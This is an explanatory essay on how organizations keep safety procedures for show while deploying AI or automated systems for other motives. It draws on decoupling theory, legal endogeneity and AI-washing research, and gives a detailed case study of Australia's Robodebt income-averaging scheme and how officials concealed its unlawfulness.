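# When organizational motives rather than safety evidence drive the deployment of AI systems

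## Why organizations adopt safety procedures that do not govern their decisions

Deploying an AI system means putting it into real use. The organization that does this may be the company that built the system or a buyer such as a hospital, police force or welfare agency. Most organizations that deploy AI systems also run safety procedures. They commission tests and audits, take legal advice, log incidents and appoint people to review the results. These procedures produce safety evidence, meaning anything that bears on whether the system will harm people in its intended use. Organizations are expected to use this evidence to decide whether to go ahead, change the plan or stop. Sometimes, though, they decide for other reasons, such as cutting costs, gaining control, keeping up with a rival or looking modern, and the safety procedures continue but do not affect the decision.

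Sociologists have studied this pattern, which they call decoupling, since the 1970s, at first in places like schools and hospitals. Horneber has since applied their theory to responsible AI work. Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organization's formal policies and what it does or achieves. Ceremonial compliance means following a rule's visible form while leaving the regulated decision unchanged. Neither term refers to motive. A hospital that buys software purely to save money may still drop it as soon as a test goes badly, while a charity that buys the same software out of kindness may never open the test report. The counterfactual test asks whether different safety evidence would have led to a different deployment decision. The theory explains why an organization might sensibly, even innocently, arrange its affairs so that the evidence would make no difference.

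### The rewards of looking proper

The founding statement is *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which tries to explain why organizations have so much formal structure when it coordinates rather little of their work. Researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding that staff broke rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspection systems were too vague to catch anything. These findings conflicted with the received view, which goes back to Max Weber, that organizations have departments, job titles and written policies because these coordinate complicated work.

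Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt such procedures because outsiders reward them for it. In any modern society, people consider some ways of organizing proper before anyone has checked whether they work. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs rationalized myths, meaning impersonal rules that treat a social purpose as a technical matter and specify the right means to it. Such a belief may be true, but it is a myth in their sense because people accept it without looking at results. For example, a No Smoking sign protects a building's owner from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Econometric analyses help to justify a plan to investors even if no one has read or believed them, and if the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. The organization gains legitimacy, the general belief among outsiders that it acts properly. Legitimacy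 brings it money, including loans and donations, as well as customers and freedom from interference. It also makes the organization more likely to survive, largely regardless of how well it does its work.

Ceremonial rules are general, so they may not fit the work at hand. A required curriculum may not suit a particular class, and a standard treatment may make little sense for a particular patient. Ceremony also costs money without adding to output, and because the rules come from different sources, they contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find each one unsatisfactory. An organization can refuse the ceremony, but then it loses the support that came with it. It can conform rigidly and cut itself off from the outside world, until people notice that nothing works. It can admit that its structure does not fit its work, but this destroys the legitimacy it sought.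 Or it can promise reform, which amounts to conceding that the present structure is inadequate.

So organizations keep the structure on display but separate it as far as they can from the work, which follows practical needs. This is the original meaning of decoupling. Its most important consequence for safety is that a decoupled organization has a reason to avoid inspection, because close monitoring would create a public record of the gap between structure and work. Managers delegate to professionals without supervising them, set vague goals, and keep performance data out of sight. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's illustration, try to ignore information on cure rates. When an organization cannot avoid inspection, it makes the inspection ceremonial too.

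Accreditors, trustees and government agencies help organizations maintain safety procedures that do not govern their decisions. They tend to accept credentials at face value, because a settled relationship is more predictable than constant checking. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) goes further and argues that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organizations to adopt it only ceremonially. If that is right, regulators that ask for safety reports may sometimes intend them to be a formality.

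Decoupling depends on good faith rather than fraud. People assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and this often makes them try harder and fix problems informally. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations do more harm than good overall. They also limit the argument's scope. A car maker has less room for ceremonial procedures than a school, because customers and governments can inspect every car it sells but cannot inspect graduates in the same way. For an AI system, the room for such procedures depends on who sees its mistakes. Users of a translation tool will quickly notice garbled menus. If a system ranks loan applicants badly, each applicant sees only one refusal and has nothing to compare it to, so the theory gives more reason to expect practice to diverge from the paperwork.

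### Why the procedures look alike

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The iron cage revisited*, describe three pressures that make organizations in the same field grow similar, a tendency they call isomorphism. Coercive pressure comes from anyone with power over the organization, such as a state that passes a law or a large customer that requires its suppliers to hold a certificate. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who do not know what works copy a peer who seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same standards in school and carry them from one employer to the next.

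All three can influence an organization's decision to buy an AI system and, later, its choice of safety procedures for that system. For example, a bank might buy a chatbot because its rival has one, then publish the same ethics principles as the rival because its new compliance chief helped write them while working for the rival.

The evidence for this theory is less clear than its fame suggests. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, reviewed several decades of research and found that most studies assume organizations grow alike and then trace how a practice spreads. Few studies check whether organizations do grow alike, and their results disagree. Programs at American colleges became more varied as the field matured. Among British public bodies, researchers found a great deal of isomorphism when they measured compliance with outside pressure, but much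 less when they measured convergence on a common practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that the proposition needs more work before it can be properly falsified. The fact that every firm in an industry has the same AI policy is therefore poor evidence about why any one of them has it. Firms may have copied the policy, a law may require it, or it may work.

### When the procedure runs and still changes nothing

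Meyer and Rowan had in mind policies that organizations adopt but do not carry out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling and distinguish it from means-ends decoupling, in which an organization carries out a policy that fails to achieve its stated purpose. They argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential of the two. Demands for accountability and transparency now push organizations to do what their policies prescribe, including in areas where nobody knows whether doing it helps.

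If a company announces outside audits of its AI systems and never commissions one, an inspector can quickly find out by asking for the reports. The failure is harder to detect if a competent auditor examines every system on time each year but measures average accuracy, when the harm falls on a small group. The inspector will then receive reports that are in order, but the average will conceal the harm.

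Bromley and Powell name three consequences of this condition: the organization's internal structure grows more complex, it reforms itself constantly, and it diverts resources from its core goals. Diverting resources can itself be a safety problem, since an engineer who spends time filling in a risk register has less time to test the system.

Means-ends decoupling also complicates the counterfactual test. A firm might cancel every system that fails a worthless audit. The audit would then govern the firm's decisions without making the public safer. Evaluators have to check both whether a result could have changed the decision and whether the result was related to harm.

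### How a company's paperwork becomes the legal standard

Courts often do not break this pattern, even though judges have to look at the facts. Lauren Edelman, an American scholar of law and organizations, developed the theory of legal endogeneity to explain why. It holds that organizations come to shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

*The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Lauren Edelman's book *Working Law*, describes how grievance procedures became a legal defense for employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination at work in very general terms and did not specify what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and consultants introduced grievance procedures, diversity training and annual performance ratings, which employers' lawyers then presented in court as proof that their clients did not intend to discriminate. Judges at first mentioned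 grievance procedures only occasionally, but later treated them as relevant. In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted them as a defense in cases of hostile-environment harassment. By then, employers had a good legal reason to keep the procedures whether or not they reduced harassment.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred the absence of discrimination from the mere presence of such procedures. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to examine who won. They counted a judge as deferring only if the opinion used a procedure as evidence for the employer without seriously examining whether it worked. One of their examples is *Leopold v. Baccarat*,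 a New York case in which the employer's policy required an employee to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing. The court acknowledged the defect but ruled for the employer.

Deference of this sort appeared in 20 to 30 percent of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30 percent of cases by the mid-1990s. In one of Krieger and colleagues' regressions, each procedure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds (a coefficient of −1.10). The effect was nearly as large as that of a procedure the judge had examined and found adequate (−1.19).

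The causation could be reversed, since a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the procedure to make the ruling look better supported. Krieger and colleagues concede this but doubt that it fully explains the effect. The effect is strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise lean toward employees. It also persists in rulings on employers' motions for summary judgment, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee.

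Not all such procedures are empty. Goals and timetables for promoting women and minorities, enforced from outside the company, changed who became a manager. Stryker, in *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), likewise cautions that management's version of compliance is not always detrimental. Edelman's account applies where the law imposes a broad duty, states no criteria for meeting it, and leaves the industry to invent the details. Any AI law that requires only "reasonable" risk management would create the same conditions, and companies' existing procedures would be the most readily available standard for a court applying it.

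### An AI system can be for show as well

An AI system, like a safety procedure, can be ceremonial if an organization acquires it or talks about it mainly to look capable. Meyer and Rowan counted technologies among their myths because using a fashionable technique makes an organization look modern regardless of what the technique does. The system and its review don't have to be ceremonial together. A firm can run a useful system that it reviewed only for show, or honestly review a chatbot that it bought for publicity. If both the system and the review are for show, nobody involved has much reason to find out whether the system works.

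Talking up AI that a company barely has goes by the name of AI washing, after greenwashing. In 1977 Meyer and Rowan suggested an experiment to see whether banks would lend more to firms with fashionable structures. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, did something close to it with Chinese data. They took companies listed on China's domestic stock market from 2015 to 2024, left out financial firms and firms in distress, and had 34,924 firm-years. For each year before 2021 they counted AI keywords in each annual report and estimated how many one would expect given the firm's patents:

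AI words = α₀ + α₁ × AI patents + firm controls + industry effect + residual

Word and patent counts are in logarithms. A positive residual means that a firm talks about AI more than its patents account for. Firms whose residuals averaged above zero made up the AI-washing group. The outcome was the cost of debt, measured as interest, fees and other financial expenses divided by total liabilities.

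Before 2021, the AI-washing firms' cost of debt was roughly 30 to 40 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower than other firms', when the average across the whole sample was 1.69 percent. Then China released its 14th Five-Year Plan, which ranked AI first among seven frontier fields of science and technology. The Plan set no penalty for exaggeration, but Xu and colleagues interpret it as giving lenders a reason to check more carefully which firms really had AI. The gap shrank to 10 to 15 basis points. In a difference-in-differences comparison, which removes changes common to both groups, the AI-washing firms' cost of debt rose by 12.5 to 19.3 basis points relative to the rest. The rise was no larger for firms with regulatory violations or inquiries, which suggests that lenders rather than regulators disciplined the firms. It was larger for firms that drew more attention from analysts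 and smaller for firms with banks close by.

The "AI washer" label is the weak point. Residuals from a regression like this average out to zero, so some firms will always land above the line, and the method would label them AI washers even if every company in the country were scrupulously honest. It also counts only patents as real AI, so a firm that buys good software, uses it well and patents nothing will look like a pretender. Xu and colleagues partly answer these objections. They report that firms with high residuals were more likely to commit regulatory violations afterward and to face regulators' inquiries two years later, which one would not expect of honest users. The timing is also a slight problem, because the gap had begun to close in the year before the Plan.

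Even with those doubts, the study supports a modest version of Meyer and Rowan's claim. Lenders gave better terms to firms that talked about AI more than their patents justified, and the advantage shrank once lenders had more reason to check. Borrowing costs do not show whether any of the firms' AI systems harmed anyone.

### Would a different result have changed the decision?

The counterfactual test is useful when it considers whether the decision would have changed in response to results that were realistic possibilities when testing began and that the organization's own standards would class as bad. Considering whether *any* evidence would have changed the decision makes the test too easy to pass, since almost any organization would back out if an audit found that its system electrocuted people. A delay, a smaller rollout or a redesign counts as a changed decision, as does a cancellation.

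Two hypothetical electricity suppliers, Alder and Birch, each plan to let the same AI system choose which indebted households to disconnect, and each expects to save four million dollars a year. They hire the same auditor, who reports to both that 1 in 200 of the households the system selects contains someone who depends on medical equipment. Both companies have published a limit of 1 in 100, and both switch the system on in September.

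Alder's board set the limit in March, read the report in June and signed the contract in July. Its head of customer safety had the right to refuse, and had used it two years earlier to cancel a billing system over a smaller problem. Birch's directors signed in January, wrote the savings into the February budget and gave the disconnection staff notice in March. They ordered the audit in May, after someone noticed that the regulator's form had a box for it. If the auditor had found 1 in 20, Alder would have cancelled, while Birch would have asked for clarification and gone ahead in September as planned.

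Alder and Birch have the same motive, the same report and the same start date, so nobody outside can tell them apart. This time, their systems also pose the same risk to customers. But Birch's customers, unlike Alder's, were protected only because the result happened to be good.

An investigator can't observe whether a worse audit result would have changed a firm's decision, so they have to infer it from records of what happened. The order of events is the easiest to establish. Birch's contract, budget and layoffs all came before its audit. Order alone proves little, because a firm can sign a contract early and keep the right to withdraw at little cost. It is more useful to ask how much withdrawing would have cost by the time the audit results arrived.

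A bad result that did arrive is much stronger evidence. If an organization received a damaging test or legal opinion and carried on unchanged, the counterfactual is no longer hypothetical. Withholding such a result from people who could have objected points the same way, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson draw it out as a corollary of the theory: organizations that decouple will try to avoid scrutiny, or at least to control it. (Lawyers also sit on reports out of habit, so secrecy on its own counts for less than secrecy plus an unchanged plan.)

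An investigator can also check whether managers earned bonuses for savings while nobody's career depended on preventing harm, and whether any one person had both the duty and the power to stop the system. Krieger and colleagues describe equal-opportunity offices that employers set up but gave no real authority over discriminatory behavior. A safety team that can only advise is in much the same position. A chief executive who could halt any system but has no duty to read the audit has the reverse problem. These conditions make indifference to evidence likely, but finding them alone does not show that it occurred.

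### Other explanations for the same facts

An organization can deploy a system despite bad evidence without its safety procedures being ceremonial. It may have made an ordinary cost-benefit choice, in which it used the evidence to estimate the expected harm *H*, compared that with the expected benefit *B*, and went ahead because *B* was larger. That may be callous, but the evidence governed the decision, because a large enough *H* would have reversed it. Signs of such a choice include an estimate of *H* that predates the decision, preferably along with other projects the organization dropped because their estimates were worse. However, if a firm counts only the harm it will have to pay for, its estimate of *H* may hardly change whatever the audit finds. In that case, the decision fails the counterfactual test even though the firm did a cost-benefit analysis.

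Economists might instead explain this as a principal-agent problem. Managers act on behalf of owners, and contractors on behalf of ministries, but they have their own interests and usually know more than the people they serve. They can therefore withhold bad news that is inconvenient to them. The board's reaction when it learns the news distinguishes this from decoupling at the top. If it halts the project within a week, its agents were at fault, but it cannot blame them if it had the report all along. Sometimes both explanations apply. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining institutional decoupling* examines large American corporations that adopted programs to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders wanted proof that someone was controlling the managers. Some corporations carried out the programs, but others left them largely symbolic, so the managers the policy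 was meant to restrain kept control of the money.

Honest error can produce a gap between policy and practice, and it is more common than scandals might suggest. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. In firms under identical pressures, practice diverged from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. One can distinguish error from indifference by looking at what people believed and what they did when they learned they were wrong. A team that misread a test will normally correct the system once someone points out the mistake. If the team instead argues about the wording of the disclosure and leaves the system running, honest error becomes hard to defend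 as an explanation.

Gradual acceptance of warning signs is the hardest case to distinguish from decoupling. An error rate slightly exceeds the limit, nothing terrible happens, and staff come to treat the new rate as normal. Some months later it rises again. Eventually the organization ignores results that would have stopped it at the start, and by then only its history distinguishes it from Birch. If the cause was drift, the record should show that evidence constrained some early decisions and that the limits then loosened step by step, often with a sincere technical argument for each step. A ceremonial process has no such earlier period. The distinction matters because a firm limit that nobody can renegotiate mid-project could stop drift but would do nothing at Birch.

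### When empty promises acquire force

Safety commitments adopted for show may later come to govern practice, which is a serious objection to treating them as worthless. Researchers call this process recoupling. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard under which banks assess the social and environmental risks of the large projects they finance. They traced how such a standard moves from formal adoption toward collective acceptance, and looked for the cause in the stories that banks and their observers came to share about it. A bank that has promised in public to screen its projects gives its critics a standard to quote. It also hires people to run the screening, and some of them will take the job seriously. Meyer and Rowan had similarly noticed that people who keep up a facade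 often commit themselves to making things work behind it.

Xu and colleagues' data may show a weak version of this. They predicted that once lenders started checking, AI-washing firms would talk less about AI and patent more. A joint test across borrowing costs, credit, AI talk and patents was statistically significant.

In Edelman's history, the opposite happened. Employers' procedures were public for decades and employees quoted them in court, but employers did not change their practice to match. Instead, courts lowered the legal standard to fit the procedures. The outcome seems to depend on whether someone with leverage compares an organization's promises with its conduct, as lenders in China apparently began to do and many American judges declined to do. The counterfactual test therefore applies to a decision at a particular date. Birch published its limit of 1 in 100 for show, but if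 an employee leaks a worse audit result three years later and a court holds the company to its limit, the limit will have stopped a deployment.

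## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the search for budget savings

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used simple automation, not machine learning, to claim money back from current and former welfare recipients. It began in 2015 and ran for about four years. Although its central calculation was basic division, the scheme is a useful case for studying AI deployment because public inquiries later obtained internal records showing why officials wanted it and what they knew about it. The inquiry behind the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) received over 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses.

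### How averaging produced false debts

The Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and law, while the Department of Human Services paid benefits under the name Centrelink and pursued overpayments. The law tied each fortnightly payment to the income a person actually received in that fortnight, so that people got help when they earned little. Recipients declared their fortnightly earnings to Human Services, but employers reported pay to the tax office for a longer period, often the whole financial year.

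Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year, its officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 most suspicious cases, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to go online and explain the mismatch themselves. If someone did not respond, could not explain it, or agreed that the annual total was right, the system used income averaging, spreading the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and treating the result as that person's fortnightly income.

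Suppose a shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the next 13. She truthfully declares no income while on benefits. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the system divides by 26, giving her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had none. Under an invented rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight, she appears to owe $450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,850. The scheme's 10 percent penalty brings the bill to $6,435, although she actually owes nothing. The system also underestimates her income while she was working, but this does not reduce the bill because she claimed no benefits then.

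Averaging gives the right answer for someone on steady pay throughout the period, but many welfare recipients have casual or intermittent work. Human Services had previously used averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. In 2014, before it sent the plan to any minister, the department checked the method against debts that staff had calculated by hand. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that the department found differences in just over 95 percent of cases. That figure counts small differences along with large ones, so it shows that the method was nearly always wrong but not how much money was at stake.

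### A budget proposal that left out the method

The coalition government elected in 2013 ranked budget control and debt reduction second among its priorities. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services in December 2014, said in an interview that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat." Human Services' compliance branch was already under pressure to carry out more reviews. In June 2014 its staff proposed using income averaging much more widely and wrote that the law allowed it, misreading a section that permits averaging only in specified circumstances. The two officials most involved were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at that stage that the plan was unlawful.

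In late 2014, Social Services' own lawyers advised that a debt calculated by smoothing annual income might not be consistent with the legislation, and policy staff warned that such debts might be wrong. Social Services passed these objections to Human Services in January 2015. Human Services responded by deleting the words "smoothing," "averaging" and "apportioning" from a draft brief for Morrison, along with the statement that legislative change was needed. After further exchanges, the final brief warned that the plan would need new legislation but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the plan and the necessary legal changes.

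By 3 March the brief had become a budget proposal for ministers that mentioned neither legal risk nor averaging. It stated that no legislation was required and that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, and the May budget counted on $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, with most of the savings coming from this one.

It is hard to believe that anyone fixed the legal problem between the February brief and the March proposal, because the forecast savings from the same 866,857 reviews fell only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. Without averaging, officials would have had to obtain fortnightly pay records for a huge number of people, and the savings would surely have fallen much further. The alternative was to ask Parliament to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received benefits years earlier,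 which the Royal Commission thought would certainly have met public and parliamentary opposition.

The written record therefore clearly shows that the plan fails the counterfactual test. The department responsible for the law provided the adverse evidence before the decision, but officials kept the scheme and changed how they described it.

### Launch and public criticism

Human Services ran a pilot in May and June 2015 with 1,000 recipients and then another 1,600. About 60 percent of them did not respond, a much higher share than the budget process had assumed. Because the department used averaging when people did not respond, it now had reason to expect that most people would face debts calculated by this unreliable method. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but according to an email that November, the brief would not go to her.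 A manual version of the scheme had already started in July.

The online system followed in July 2016, at first for small groups. The last stage of the trial covered about 1,000 recipients, and in September the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. It had not properly evaluated the pilot, and it had scheduled user testing of the screens for 2017. Many former welfare recipients had moved house and never saw a letter. Staff had deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, because the savings depended on keeping employees out of the process. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, yet officials kept describing averaging as a last resort.

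Newspapers and social media filled with stories of false debts in December 2016. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organizations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services explaining why averaging produced errors. Journalists reported a young man's suicide. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had raised concerns with her managers a year earlier, wrote directly to the secretary in January 2017. The Royal Commission considers this the point when the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme.

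Officials changed the scheme in response to evidence about confusing screens and missing letters, but kept the calculation on which the savings depended, despite evidence of problems with it. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, made the system easier to use and required a manual step before averaging. The department was able to turn averaging off, and did so from February to August 2017 for people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review. The Royal Commission accepted that Tudge partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its image and would not consider significant changes to its fundamental features.

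### How a misled Ombudsman became a witness for the defense

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The inquiry's scope included whether the scheme was lawful. Three Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January without mentioning the 2014 legal advice, which, according to the Royal Commission, all three knew about. Two days later, one of them asked for a new opinion from a lawyer who had worked on the 2014 advice. The lawyer wrote that Human Services could rely on averaged income as a last resort, but cited no statute or case to support this. The Royal Commission found that pressure from the official had influenced the opinion.

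On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. The department sent the new opinion and withheld the old one. But Human Services had separately handed over the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, which referred to legislative change, and the Ombudsman's staff asked about that. On 1 March Social Services produced both opinions and claimed that they differed because Human Services had responded to the 2014 concerns by giving recipients a chance to correct the figures, but the plan had always included that chance.

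The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticized many technical faults but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law and raised accurate debts on the available information. It did not address whether any legislation authorized averaging. It included a letter from the secretary of Social Services, Finn Pratt, asserting that the scheme operated lawfully. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked the claim. The Ombudsman gave Pratt's assurance substantial weight. From then on, ministers and officials cited the report as proof of lawfulness to journalists, opposition politicians, academics and a Senate committee, which gave their own departments' claim the authority of an independent official.

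The Ombudsman's report also influenced people inside the government. Michael Keenan, who became Minister for Human Services in December 2017, received a briefing that overstated its conclusions, and he told the Royal Commission that he had relied on the report. An investigation that misses the central fault can do more damage than no investigation, because later critics must explain why the investigator was wrong.

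Deception does not fully excuse the Ombudsman's office. It had the legal power to compel answers and documents, and the inconsistent replies gave it good reason to do so. It did not obtain its own legal advice, and it let Human Services contribute so much to its report that officials came to see the contents as negotiable. In 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality, but removed the section after the new secretary of Human Services, Renée Leon, wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain." Two weeks later, government lawyers advised her department otherwise, but she did not correct her statement to the Ombudsman.

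### Evidence that officially did not exist

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, Professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt and ordered Human Services to recalculate from real salary records. Other members reached similar conclusions. Human Services did not appeal. It dealt with the individual debts but left the scheme unchanged and went on averaging everyone else's income, which it could do quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. Social Services began an appeal against one such ruling in 2018 but dropped it. An internal memo had pointed out that the case would draw public attention to whether the scheme was legal.

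The consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) worked on the scheme's operational problems from February to June 2017 and nearly completed a critical report. Human Services paid the balance of the contract but never received the report. The Royal Commission inferred that Kathryn Campbell, then the department's secretary, had decided against delivery because the findings would damage the department's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people connected with the scheme and asked PwC for any record of an instruction not to deliver the report. PwC provided eight documents, none of which contained such an instruction (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026).

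Social Services handled unwelcome legal advice similarly. After Carney published an article criticizing the scheme, the department hired the law firm Clayton Utz, which advised in a draft opinion of August 2018 that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. The department paid the invoice but never asked for a final version, so officials could say with some accuracy that they had no final advice from Clayton Utz, just as they had no finished report from PwC. Nobody briefed the minister, and the government kept issuing debts for more than another year.

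Other bodies looked too narrowly or accepted what they were told. In January 2017, the office that coordinates the government's legal services asked Human Services whether the scheme raised a significant legal issue, then dropped the matter after an unrecorded conversation with the department's chief lawyer. The Information Commissioner, who oversees privacy law, chose three limited assessments instead of an investigation, and so had no power to compel documents. Hardly any of these bodies knew what the others had found. For example, as far as the Royal Commission could tell, Carney's ruling never reached the Ombudsman, although it came out a month before the Ombudsman's report.

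### How two court cases ended it

In 2019 two women, Masterton and Amato, separately asked the Federal Court to review their debts. Human Services used other evidence to recalculate Masterton's debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the government's solicitors had now advised in writing that averaging could not establish her debt. They suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the federal government's most senior barrister, for advice, and officials took five months to prepare the request.

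The Solicitor-General replied on 24 September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, did not receive the opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts on averaged data alone. Amato's case ended with a settlement and a court declaration to the same effect, and the scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

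Social Services' lawyers in 2014 and Carney in 2017 had already made much the same arguments that later persuaded the Solicitor-General. But a Federal Court ruling would be public and would apply to the method itself, so the department could not follow it in one case and ignore it in the next. Even the court challenge nearly failed, because the government could cancel the debt of anyone who sued. It helped that Amato filed her claim while officials still had to seek advice because of Masterton's case.

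### The savings that never came

According to the Attorney-General's Department's final figures, the government budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22 but obtained an estimated $406 million, under 9 percent of that. It spent $971 million on running the scheme and winding it back, for a net loss of about $565 million. Part of the shortfall arose because officials estimated the number of debts from the number of mismatches in the old data, although a mismatch need not mean an overpayment and earlier reviews had probably already found most of the large overpayments. The online system also worked so badly that Human Services had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions.

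A Senate committee, in *Accountability and justice* (2022), estimated that the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. According to the Royal Commission's slightly different figures, the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The damage went beyond money. The mothers of two young men who died by suicide gave evidence to the Royal Commission, which also knew of a third death that appeared to result from one of the scheme's letters and was confident there had been others.

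Recipients also brought a class action for compensation. They settled in 2021 and received about $112 million the following year, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the successor to Human Services. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the first settlement had not taken into account, and the claimants appealed. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the average share is $3,800. The Department of Social Services said in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* that it expected payments to begin before the end of 2026. This money is not part of the $565 million loss, so the true cost is considerably higher.

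### Deception, blunder or institution?

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion in hiding the scheme's lack of a legal basis. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector then found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent former judge reopened the matter.

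*Operation Myrtleford*, published in March 2026, found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff in 2015 by representing that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found that the other four (Campbell, Morrison, the Social Services official Catherine Halbert and Human Services' chief lawyer Annette Musolino) had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because proof beyond reasonable doubt would have required more admissible evidence, and a criminal court could not hear key admissions witnesses had made to the commission.

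These findings suggest a simpler explanation than decoupling: two people lied at critical moments, and everyone else acted on bad information. There is something to this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it very likely that competent independent legal advice in 2015 would have prevented Cabinet from approving the scheme as it stood. Robert's conduct in 2019 fits too. By his own diary note, he ordered officials to stop using the tax data ten days after he received the Solicitor-General's opinion, much as one would expect of a minister whose subordinates had kept the bad news from him. (The Royal Commission found, however, that he had learned of the earlier draft advice in July.)

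The two lies explain only part of the history. Withnell had handed over the compliance branch by early 2016, before the online system started, and when Wilson misled the Ombudsman, the scheme was already sending thousands of letters a week. Ministers could read about the false debts in the newspapers. Christian Porter, Morrison's successor as Minister for Social Services, knew by early 2017 that the scheme used averaging, but did not ask to see any legal advice. Many of the lawyers, managers and ministers who came later were not shown to have lied, but they avoided asking whether the scheme was lawful because the answer might have been unwelcome. Lawyers at Human Services testified that the department's culture discouraged them from giving independent advice.

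The two inquiries disagree about Morrison's conduct. The Royal Commission held that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he had signed a brief saying that the plan needed legislation and did not ask why the proposal a few weeks later said the opposite. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it improbable that he noticed the contradiction. His portfolio had submitted 51 proposals, the committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and ministers worked from summaries and usually paid little regard to the attached documents. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this finding as clearing him.

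The National Anti-Corruption Commission's account, if correct, places less blame on Morrison and more on the Cabinet process. Officials answered no to a checklist question about whether the proposal required legislation, and ministers trusted the answer because a department had signed it. Meyer and Rowan described much the same reliance on good faith in place of inspection. Withnell's deception depended on a procedure in which nobody would compare the checklist with the legal advice. The factors that the commission listed as contributing to his conduct are also largely institutional: his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, an unrealistic timetable, and a superior who pressed staff to deliver.

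Incompetence is the remaining possible explanation. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement in 2021, wrote that between a blunder and a conspiracy "one should usually choose a stuff up," but he had not seen the evidence that the Royal Commission later gathered. Incompetence fits the compliance staff who misread a statute in 2014 quite well, but it cannot explain why officials withheld the contrary advice three years later. The case summary in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the second settlement, lists "ministerial incompetence" together with knowledge of the unlawfulness or "reckless indifference" to it.

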